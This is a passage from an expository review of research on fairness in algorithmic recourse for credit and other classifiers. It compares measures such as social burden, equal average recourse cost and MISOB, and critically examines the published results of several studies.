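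Equalising true positive rates therefore removes only one source of a gap in social burden. If the classifier accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group, but wrongly refused people face a cost of 1 in one group and 3 in the other, the social burdens are 0.2 and 0.6. The sources can also offset each other. In the Taiwanese sample, women face a higher cost per refusal than men, but their acceptance-weighted cost is slightly lower, at about 0.046 compared with 0.049.

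### What the measures over refused people are for

There is good reason to keep the older measures, because they answer a different question. Gupta and colleagues present equal recourse as a remedy for one specific kind of unfairness, and argue that recourse is worth asking about even when the classification is unfair in other respects. A refused applicant who wants to know whether people like her find it harder to reverse the decision is asking about the cost per refusal, which does not depend on how many other people were refused.

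Like the FaiR-N version, the acceptance-weighted cost has the drawback of combining two problems in one figure: how many people are refused and how hard recourse is for them. A lender that refuses 10% of a group, with a recourse cost of 10 each, gets the same figure of 1 as a lender that refuses everyone with a recourse cost of 1 each, although the first should make recourse easier and the second should refuse fewer people.

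Social burden can also miss differences in recourse between groups. In the credit-card example it is zero for both groups, because the lender never refuses a qualified person. An auditor who used only social burden would find nothing wrong, although one group's refused members have twice as far to go to be approved. This gap doesn't matter if the purpose of recourse is to correct the classifier's mistakes, since there are none to correct. It does matter if the purpose is to let people improve their situation, as Gupta and colleagues' appeal to agency suggests.

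Social burden is also harder to measure outside benchmark datasets, which record an outcome for every person. Measuring it requires knowing which refused people were qualified, and a lender never learns whether someone it turned down would have repaid.

Even so, a measure over refused people is not enough as the only test, since a classifier can improve its score by refusing more people who are close to the boundary. The practical solution is to publish the refusal rate and the cost per refusal separately for each group. Readers can calculate the product from these figures, but could not recover them from the product alone. Raimondi and colleagues similarly report two separate figures, the ratio of average costs and the difference in the share of people who have any recourse, and require a classifier to be within tolerance on both.

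### Equalising true positive rates

Barrainkua and colleagues also tested how correcting a classifier's decisions affects recourse. They used a standard method (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) that randomly changes some of a trained classifier's decisions until the groups' true positive rates match. They then measured the social burden of the worst-off group on three datasets: Adult, German credit, and Give Me Some Credit, which records financial distress.

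They generated recourse in three ways. Growing Spheres draws random profiles at increasing distances until the classifier accepts one. A method by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell follows the classifier's gradient towards acceptance. CCHVAE looks for accepted profiles in regions where real people are common. Together with the different datasets, classifiers and protected groups, this made 21 comparisons, and the worst-off group's social burden rose in 20 of them. Here are some of the results, with standard deviations over ten random splits:

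| Data, protected groups and search method | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, race, Growing Spheres | 4.56 ± 0.01 | 4.96 ± 3.49 |
| Adult, sex, Growing Spheres | 4.73 ± 0.39 | 24.46 ± 25.08 |
| Adult, sex, CCHVAE | 6.43 ± 0.64 | 12.97 ± 4.20 |
| Adult, race and sex, Growing Spheres | 5.13 ± 0.66 | 5.12 ± 2.26 |
| Adult, race and sex, CCHVAE | 7.37 ± 0.51 | 18.25 ± 1.47 |
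| German credit, age, neural network, CCHVAE | 21.28 ± 30.30 | 71.10 ± 31.93 |
| Give Me Some Credit, age, neural network, Growing Spheres | 3.27 ± 0.88 | 5.32 ± 3.08 |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is very uncertain. The rise is larger than both standard deviations in only 6 of the 21 comparisons. The comparisons also overlap, because they test the same three search methods on each of seven combinations of data, groups and classifier. The acceptance-weighted cost of the worst-off group rose less often, in 16 of the 21.

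Much of the increase in social burden arises because the correction equalized the true positive rates mainly by lowering the higher one. On Give Me Some Credit, the neural network had accepted about 63% of the qualified people in one age group and 30% in the other. After the correction, it accepted about a quarter in both. In the first group, the share of qualified people who needed recourse doubled from 37% to 74%, and social burden is proportional to that share.

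On other datasets, the correction made the neural network reject nearly all qualified people in at least one group. Its lowest true positive rate on the German data fell from 75% to 5%. On Adult split by sex, the lowest rate fell from 32% to zero, and the rate was zero for both women and men. This satisfies equality of opportunity, but only because the classifier accepts no qualified people. The published accuracy of 80% does not fit this result, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that accepted nobody above that line could be right about at most 76% of people.

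On the Adult dataset split by race, the lowest true positive rate after the correction averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.51. Because the rate can only range from 0 to 1, some runs must have accepted nearly every qualified person and others nearly none, so the average doesn't describe a typical run.

These results give strong reason for caution about this correction, but they do not show that equal true positive rates must raise the cost of recourse. If a lender equalised the rates by raising the lower one, fewer qualified people would need recourse. MISOB, the training method that Barrainkua and colleagues propose, is designed to achieve that kind of improvement.

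### The November 2026 benchmark

Cavus and Yardimci ran the broadest test so far of whether fairer decisions bring fairer recourse. They used five datasets and compared two groups in each:

| Dataset | People | Group labelled unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 800 | Everyone except single men |
| Taiwanese credit | 7,000 | Women |
| FICO home-equity credit | 7,000 | People with under 180 months of credit history |
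| Give Me Some Credit | 25,000 | People under 35 |
| Adult | 32,561 | Women |

On each dataset, Cavus and Yardimci trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine. They sampled up to 50 refused people per group from the test data and generated recourse for them with three search methods. What-If proposes the profile of the most similar person with a favourable outcome. NICE also starts from a real person, but replaces features one at a time to keep the number of changes small. MOC evolves a population of artificial profiles that balance several goals, and they kept the one closest to the applicant.

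This produced 3,357 counterfactuals, compared with the 4,500 there would have been with 50 people in every group. The German data alone cannot explain the shortfall, so at least one other dataset also had few refused people.

For each person they measured the distance to the counterfactual, the number of features that change, and the margin by which the counterfactual clears the decision threshold. The margin measures overshoot more than effort. They then used Friedman tests, which rank the options within each block of results and check whether some options consistently rank higher. These are the p-values for differences in the gap between groups:

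| Comparison | Distance | Features changed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three model classes | 0.058 | 0.836 | 0.289 |
| Three search methods | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.004 |
| Three bias mitigations and no mitigation | 0.002 | 0.706 | 0.580 |

Cavus and Yardimci conclude that unequal recourse depends on the search method, not the type of model. What-If produced the largest gaps, and MOC produced gaps close to zero. Their explanation is that What-If can only recommend profiles that already exist in the data, which disadvantages a group with few accepted members nearby, whereas MOC can construct a closer profile. If that is right, part of the gap an auditor finds with What-If comes from the search and not from the lender's model.

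The conclusion about model types is weaker. The p-value for distance, 0.058, is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and a test on so few datasets could easily miss a real difference. The significant results may also be less reliable. Cavus and Yardimci describe the tests as blocked by dataset, but with five blocks the test statistic cannot exceed 10 for three options, or 15 for four. They report 11.09 for the search methods and 15.29 for the mitigations, so they must have counted several results from the same dataset as separate blocks, even though those results are not independent.

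### How the cut-off at zero affects the comparison

Cavus and Yardimci replace negative gaps with zero, which hides gaps in one direction and also turns random noise into apparent unfairness. Suppose a search method treats both groups alike, but chance makes the unprivileged group's average cost 0.1 higher on one dataset and 0.1 lower on another. These gaps average to zero, but replacing the negative one with zero raises the average disparity to 0.05.

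A method looks more unfair when its costs vary more from sample to sample, so MOC may score better partly because its costs vary less. This effect is greatest where samples are smallest, as in the German data, where the unprivileged group has only 14 refused people.

### What the mitigations did

Cavus and Yardimci tested three methods that adjust the training data before anyone trains a model. Reweighting gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rare. Uniform resampling duplicates people from underrepresented groups. Preferential resampling duplicates or drops people close to the decision boundary. To judge the decisions, they divided the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's and accepted any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. Across the 15 combinations of dataset and model, the number within that range was:

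| Mitigation | Acceptance rates | True positive rates | Average gap in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.200 |
| Reweighting | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.234 |
| Uniform resampling | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0.270 |
| Preferential resampling | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0.093 |

Reweighting and uniform resampling made the decisions somewhat fairer and recourse slightly less fair. The average gap in distance rose from 0.0076 without mitigation to 0.0121 with reweighting and 0.0125 with uniform resampling. The mitigations differ significantly on only this one of the three measures, and the differences are tiny. The distance averages the changes over all features, each scaled to its range, so in a dataset with 20 features the extra 0.0045 from reweighting equals moving one feature by 9% of its range.

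Cavus and Yardimci recommend preferential resampling as the best way to improve both predictive fairness and recourse fairness. They base the recourse claim on the margin and the number of features changed, but the mitigations do not differ significantly on either. Preferential resampling also improves one kind of predictive fairness while worsening another. On the Adult dataset, it raised women's acceptance rate from about a third of men's to near equality. But fewer women than men in the data earn over $50,000, and the resulting models accepted qualified women at 1.6 to 1.8 times the rate of qualified men, far outside the range accepted as fair.

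They suggest that reweighting moves the decision boundary into regions with few unprivileged people, which would lengthen those people's route to acceptance, but they did not measure the boundary. They also note that they tested only conventional mitigations, which all act on the training data, so the results do not extend to methods that change the training objective or adjust finished decisions.

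Cavus and Yardimci's analysis may treat default as the favourable outcome in the FICO and Taiwanese datasets, in which case its recourse figures there describe how accepted people could get themselves refused. In its FICO results, people with short credit histories, the supposedly unprivileged group, have an acceptance rate 1.65 to 1.78 times that of people with long ones. In its Taiwanese results, women's acceptance rate under logistic regression is 0.57 times men's, whereas van Rosmalen and colleagues found the rates almost equal on a sample of the same dataset. The refusal rates in that sample were 3.3% for women and 5.2% for men, a ratio of 0.63, which is much closer to 0.57. Different samples and features might also explain the discrepancy. Cavus and Yardimci have published their data and code, so other researchers can check how the outcome is coded and recompute the gaps without the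 cut-off.

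## What happens when a definition becomes a training target?

Cavus and Yardimci, and also Barrainkua and colleagues, found that making a classifier's decisions fairer does not reliably make recourse fairer, so some researchers have trained for fair recourse directly. They have changed the classifier or the recommendations given to people who were refused, and one group has instead simulated changing people's circumstances. A definition that works well as a test can be a poor training target, because the easiest way to improve the score may not help anyone.

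### Equalising the average cost

Gupta and colleagues started with the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. They added a penalty for the gap in average distance to the boundary:

$$\min_{w,b,E,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\lambda E+\nu\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad |u|\le E,\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

The parameters w and b define the boundary, y_i is person i's true outcome (+1 or −1), and ξ_i measures how badly the classifier misplaces that person. The gap between the rejected groups' average distances is u, and E is the maximum allowed size of that gap. The settings ν and λ set the penalties for misplacing people and for leaving a gap, respectively.

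u depends on who is refused, which depends on the boundary the program is trying to find. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute u from the previous round's refusals, retrain, update the refusals and repeat, for ten rounds in their experiments. Without the update, u can be wrong. Suppose a group has two refused members, 1 and 3 units from the boundary, so their average distance is 2. If the boundary moves 1 unit towards them, the nearer one is accepted and the other is 2 units away. Both are better off, but the average distance among the refused is still 2. A program that kept using the old list of refusals would wrongly put it at 1.

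They tested the method on samples from four datasets, treating every feature as equally hard to change. The table gives the average reduction in the gap, on the data used for training and on new data:

| Data (people sampled) | Groups | Straight boundary, training | Straight boundary, new data | Curved boundary, training | Curved boundary, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit (5,000) | Married and other | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
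| German credit (1,000) | Women and men | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| COMPAS (1,000) | Women and men | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit (1,000) | Under 35 and older | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1%, but most of the improvement on the three small samples did not carry over to new people. The sample of 5,000 had the smallest reductions in training, but its training results matched those on new data most closely. The small samples probably did worse on new people because they had few refused people in each group, so the program could fit the boundary to those particular people.

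The penalty can also fall without any change in recourse. During training, Gupta and colleagues measure distance in units of the margin, so if the margin doubles while the boundary stays where it is, the penalty halves.

For classifiers whose inner workings are hidden, they use a simpler method. They estimate each refused person's distance from the boundary with LIME, which approximates a complicated classifier with linear ones, and then retrain with less weight on the people furthest away. A refused person four times as far from the boundary as the nearest refused person gets a weight of a quarter. Misclassifying the distant people then matters less, so the boundary should move towards them. Across three types of classifier and the same four datasets, the gap on new data fell by between 14% and 100%, while accuracy fell by up to about 7%. In 8 of the 12 combinations the gap fell more on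 new data than on the training data, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance.

### When equal averages make the classifier worse

Von Kügelgen and colleagues retested the support vector machine on synthetic data. Where a straight boundary suited the data, it did shrink the gap, at a high price:

| Synthetic data | Accuracy, ordinary version | Accuracy, equal-recourse version | Gap, ordinary version | Gap, equal-recourse version |
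|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features do not influence each other | 86.5% | 68.1% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Features influence each other linearly | 89.5% | 66.8% | 1.18 | 0.26 |
| Features influence each other nonlinearly | 88.2% | 66.3% | 0.65 | 0.25 |

A support vector machine that used only the one feature unrelated to group membership was about as accurate as the equal-recourse version, at 65.5% to 67.4%, so the equal-recourse version may have closed the gap mostly by ignoring useful information. On data that needed a curved boundary, the equal-recourse version lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. But the ordinary version's gap was already 0.07 or less, and on one dataset the equal-recourse version widened it from 0.04 to 0.37.

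Gupta and colleagues answer the charge that equalising recourse lowers the bar by saying that the bar may have been wrong to begin with. That may be a good reply for real lending data, since past decisions can distort the records that define a good borrower. It does not work for the synthetic data, because von Kügelgen and colleagues generated the true outcomes from the features alone, without reference to group, so the extra errors there are real errors. The reply is therefore a reason to investigate how the bar was set, but it cannot justify every shift in the boundary that equal averages require.

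A classifier trained to equalise average recourse costs among refused people can still refuse one group far more often. Barrainkua and colleagues trained the equal-recourse support vector machine on the data whose features influence each other linearly, and found similar average costs among the refused members of both groups. But the classifier refused a much larger share of one group, so that group's cost across all its members was much higher. The recourse penalty does not depend on how many people the classifier refuses. The term for misclassified people penalises refusing anyone whose true outcome is favourable, but it does not compare the groups.

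### Changing the recommendations

A lender can equalize the lowest cost of reversing a refusal across groups only by changing its classifier. Gupta and colleagues considered leaving the classifier alone and choosing recommendations with the same cost for each group, but rejected this. Suppose the lowest-cost action that would reverse a refusal has a cost of 1 for a man and 3 for a woman. The lender could make the recommendations equal by recommending him an action with a cost of 3, but he could still take the one with a cost of 1.

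The objection is weaker if people know only the options on a short list, such as a leaflet that a lender sends to everyone it refuses. The actions on the leaflet then determine how many people in each group can use it. Ezzeddine and colleagues address this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which steps to take. Their program starts with up to five blank actions. At each step it changes one feature in one action, then receives a reward for the resulting list. They first trained each classifier to make fair decisions, so that fair recommendations would not disguise an unfair model.

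The reward depends on the definition they want to satisfy:

- For equal effectiveness, it rises with the average success rate of the two groups and with the number of actions that work. It falls with the difference between the success rates and with the distance people have to move.
- For equal choice, it rises with the number of sufficient actions for each group. It falls with the difference between those two numbers, with the total number of actions that work, and with distance.
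- For both together, it is the sum of the two. The terms for the number of working actions then cancel, because Ezzeddine and colleagues give every term equal weight.

The equal-choice reward has no term for the success rate, so the program gains nothing by making an action work for more than 60% of a group. Here are the success rates on the Alzheimer's data, where the groups are the two sexes and the unfavourable outcome is a prediction of the disease. The second column covers one of three clusters of similar people for whom Ezzeddine and colleagues trained separate lists:

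| Training target | Everyone with the unfavourable prediction | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness, individual choice | 87% and 83% | 91% and 95% |
| Equal effectiveness, one action for the group | 76% and 79% | 94% and 100% |
| Equal choice | 61.6% and 61.1% | 79.4% and 90.5% |
| Individual choice and equal choice together | 85% and 86% | 100% and 100% |

The published percentages are consistent with groups of 86 people of one sex and 72 of the other. If those were the group sizes, training on equal choice alone produced success rates of 53 out of 86, one more than the minimum needed to reach the reward's 60% threshold, and 44 out of 72, exactly the minimum.

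In cluster 2, both sexes had the same number of options, but their success rates differed by 11 points, more than the 10 that Ezzeddine and colleagues allow when they train for equal effectiveness. The cluster is small, though. Its percentages are consistent with 27 successes among 34 people of one sex and 19 among 21 of the other, so four more successes in the first group would have made the rates almost the same.

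Combining the targets seems to do better than using either alone, but part of that is an artefact of the search. Any list that satisfies both targets also satisfies equal effectiveness, so the best list for equal effectiveness alone must do at least as well as the best combined list. In cluster 2, the list found for equal effectiveness alone did worse, so the program had not found the best one. Training can stop once a list reaches the target success rate, even if a better one exists.

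The Alzheimer's example is also an odd case of recourse because the features the program can change are three clinical scores, one of them from a cognitive screening test. A patient cannot decide to score higher, and a higher score would be evidence about the disease rather than a way of avoiding it. On the Adult census data, where the changeable features were capital gains, weekly hours and education, every target gave success rates of at least 96%, so the choice of target made little difference there.

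### Levelling down

Suppose the refused members of group 0 are 2 units from the boundary on average, and those of group 1 are 4 units away. Training could close the gap by bringing both averages to 2, to 3 or to 4. A penalty on the gap is zero in all three cases, so training will favor whichever loses the least accuracy. If both averages end up at 4, group 0 is worse off and group 1 has gained nothing.

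Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group. If the only way to bring group 1 from 4 to 3 is a boundary that pushes group 0 from 2 to 3, people can argue about whether the trade-off is worth making. But moving group 0 to 4 while group 1 stays at 4 harms group 0's members solely to make the two numbers match.

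Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to the habit of defining fairness only as a gap, which leaves equality as the only value a method can pursue. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" and point out that few theories of justice would endorse the results. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would see no benefit in moving group 0 to 4, and neither would a sufficientarian, who wants everyone to have enough. Even an egalitarian who also values welfare could object. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and can add to stigma.

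They do not rule it out entirely, but conclude that it can rarely be justified in practice, partly because researchers seldom collect or report the information needed to justify it. Gupta and colleagues, for example, report how much the gap shrank in each experiment but not the two groups' averages, so a reader cannot tell whether the worse-off group came closer to the boundary or the better-off group moved away.

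### Helping the people with the highest burden

Barrainkua and colleagues designed MISOB, short for "minimax social burden", to avoid levelling down. Its target is social burden, the expected recourse cost of qualified people whom the classifier wrongly refuses. The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way until it is reasonably accurate.
2. Generate recourse for each qualified person in the training data whom the classifier refuses, and record its cost as b. Everyone else has a b of zero.
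3. Retrain with extra weight on the people with a high b.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

The weight of person i is

$$1+\alpha N\,\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

N is the number of people in the dataset or current batch, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a batch has ten people and α is 0.3. If the classifier wrongly refuses two of them, with recourse costs of 1 and 3, their weights are 1.75 and 3.25, and the other eight each have a weight of 1.

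The extra weight always adds up to αN, however few people are wrongly refused. In the experiments, each batch had 256 people and α was 0.3, so the only wrongly refused person in a batch would have a weight of about 78. This may help explain why accuracy can suffer when α is above 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues' reweighting gives less weight to everyone who is refused and far from the boundary, including people who should have been accepted. MISOB instead gives those wrongly refused people the most weight.

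On the Adult data split by race, with recourse from the random search method Growing Spheres, the results were:

| | Ordinary training | MISOB |
|---|---|---|
| Social burden, worst-off group | 4.56 | 3.01 |
| Gap in social burden | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Social burden, best-off group (implied) | 4.53 | 2.16 |
| Lowest true positive rate | 27% | 52% |
| Lowest acceptance rate | 6% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 82% |

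Every group is better off, but the classifier has become far less fair if judged only by the gap between groups. Barrainkua and colleagues tested 21 combinations of data, groups, classifier and search method. The worst-off group's burden fell in all of them, while the gap rose in 10 and fell in 11. Accuracy never dropped by more than two percentage points. The results on the German credit data are much less certain, since the standard deviations are often larger than the improvements.

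Most of the improvement by race seems to come from the classifier wrongly refusing fewer people rather than from easier recourse. If the group with the highest burden also has the lowest true positive rate, the average cost of recourse for a wrongly refused person barely changed, from about 6.2 before (4.56 ÷ 0.73) to 6.3 after (3.01 ÷ 0.48).

The original classifier accepted only about a quarter of the qualified people in one group, so lowering the cut-off for everyone would also have reduced the burden. Barrainkua and colleagues compared MISOB with the uncorrected classifier and with the correction that equalises true positive rates, but not with a lower cut-off or with equal extra weight for all qualified people. Without those comparisons, it is hard to tell how much the recourse costs in the formula contribute.

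### Is the worst-off group the right target?

MISOB's formula gives weight to individuals regardless of their group, so despite its name, it does not directly minimise the worst-off group's burden. A lender does not have to collect anyone's race or sex for training, and an auditor can later check groups that nobody thought of beforehand, such as young Indigenous women. However, no particular group is guaranteed to benefit. If most of the burden fell on a large group, a small group with a higher burden per person could get little of the extra weight.

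The argument for judging the result by the worst-off group is that the measure improves only when that group becomes better off, so making the other group worse off gains nothing. Barrainkua and colleagues also point out that the ideal social burden is zero for everyone, so it is strange to equalise it at a high level.

But the worst-off group's figure does not reflect how other groups fare. Judged by that figure alone, a classifier with burdens of 3.00 and 3.00 beats MISOB's 3.01 and 2.16, even though it lowers one group's burden by only 0.01 and raises the other's by 0.84. The figure also depends on how finely the auditor divides people, because among many small groups, one may have the highest average by chance.

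The wider gap may also matter in itself. After MISOB, the worst-off racial group's burden is about 40% higher than the best-off group's, whereas the two were almost equal before. If a lender can offer a loan to everyone who qualifies, the worst-off group seems to have little reason to prefer the original classifier. But if an employer has only ten promotions a year, relative position matters. Wrongly refused employees of one race may fill the places first if they can reverse the decision more quickly, even though both groups have less to do than before.

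Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a different target, which they call levelling up. The developer sets a minimum acceptable rate and trains the classifier so that every group reaches it. If the minimum true positive rate were 50%, the original Adult classifier would fail at 27% and MISOB's would pass at 52%. A classifier that accepted no qualified people in either group would also fail, even though the gap between the groups would be zero. The same approach would work with a ceiling on social burden or recourse cost. A group that has reached the minimum gets no further help, and someone still has to choose that minimum, but the choice is at least explicit.

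### Changing people's circumstances

All these methods leave the population as it is. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that constraining the classifier also burdens its user, since a bank might have to issue credit cards it would otherwise have refused. They suggest that the better remedy is sometimes a societal intervention, such as a subsidy or tax break, that changes people's records instead of the classifier.

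The example is the credit-card lender from the previous section, with a subsidy for the group whose incomes vary more. In the simulation, a randomly chosen share of that group's members with incomes below a threshold receive a fixed payment, which is never large enough to change the lender's decision. The cost is the total amount paid, and the benefit is the reduction in the gap between the groups' average shortfalls.

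The threshold and the payment can vary a good deal without changing the result:

| Who receives the payment | Payment | Share of the group | Cost per member of the group | Gap in average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Incomes below −3 | 3 | 6.7% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Incomes below −0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Incomes below −1.5 | 1.5 | 23% | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend choosing the policy with the best balance of cost and benefit, but in this example that balance is the same for every policy, because each unit of money reduces the recipient's shortfall by one unit. The choice between a large payment to a few people and a small payment to many therefore depends on who should get the help, which an average cannot determine. A prioritarian would favour the second row, where the money goes to the people furthest from approval.

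A subsidy leaves the approval threshold unchanged, so it avoids the objection that it lowers the bar. It also avoids levelling down, since nobody's recourse gets worse. Its weakness is that everyone who receives the payment is still refused, and the lender's decision changes only if they make up the rest of the shortfall. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also doubt whether it is right to intervene on every member of a subgroup, because some people who get a credit card may be unable to pay their bills, which would harm them, the bank or society.

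They suggest choosing recipients with their individual measure, which compares a person's recourse cost with what it would have been in the other group. That would direct the money to people disadvantaged by their group membership, not simply to those with the lowest incomes. It would also make a public payment depend on a causal model's estimate of what a person would have been like in the other group, which no data can confirm.
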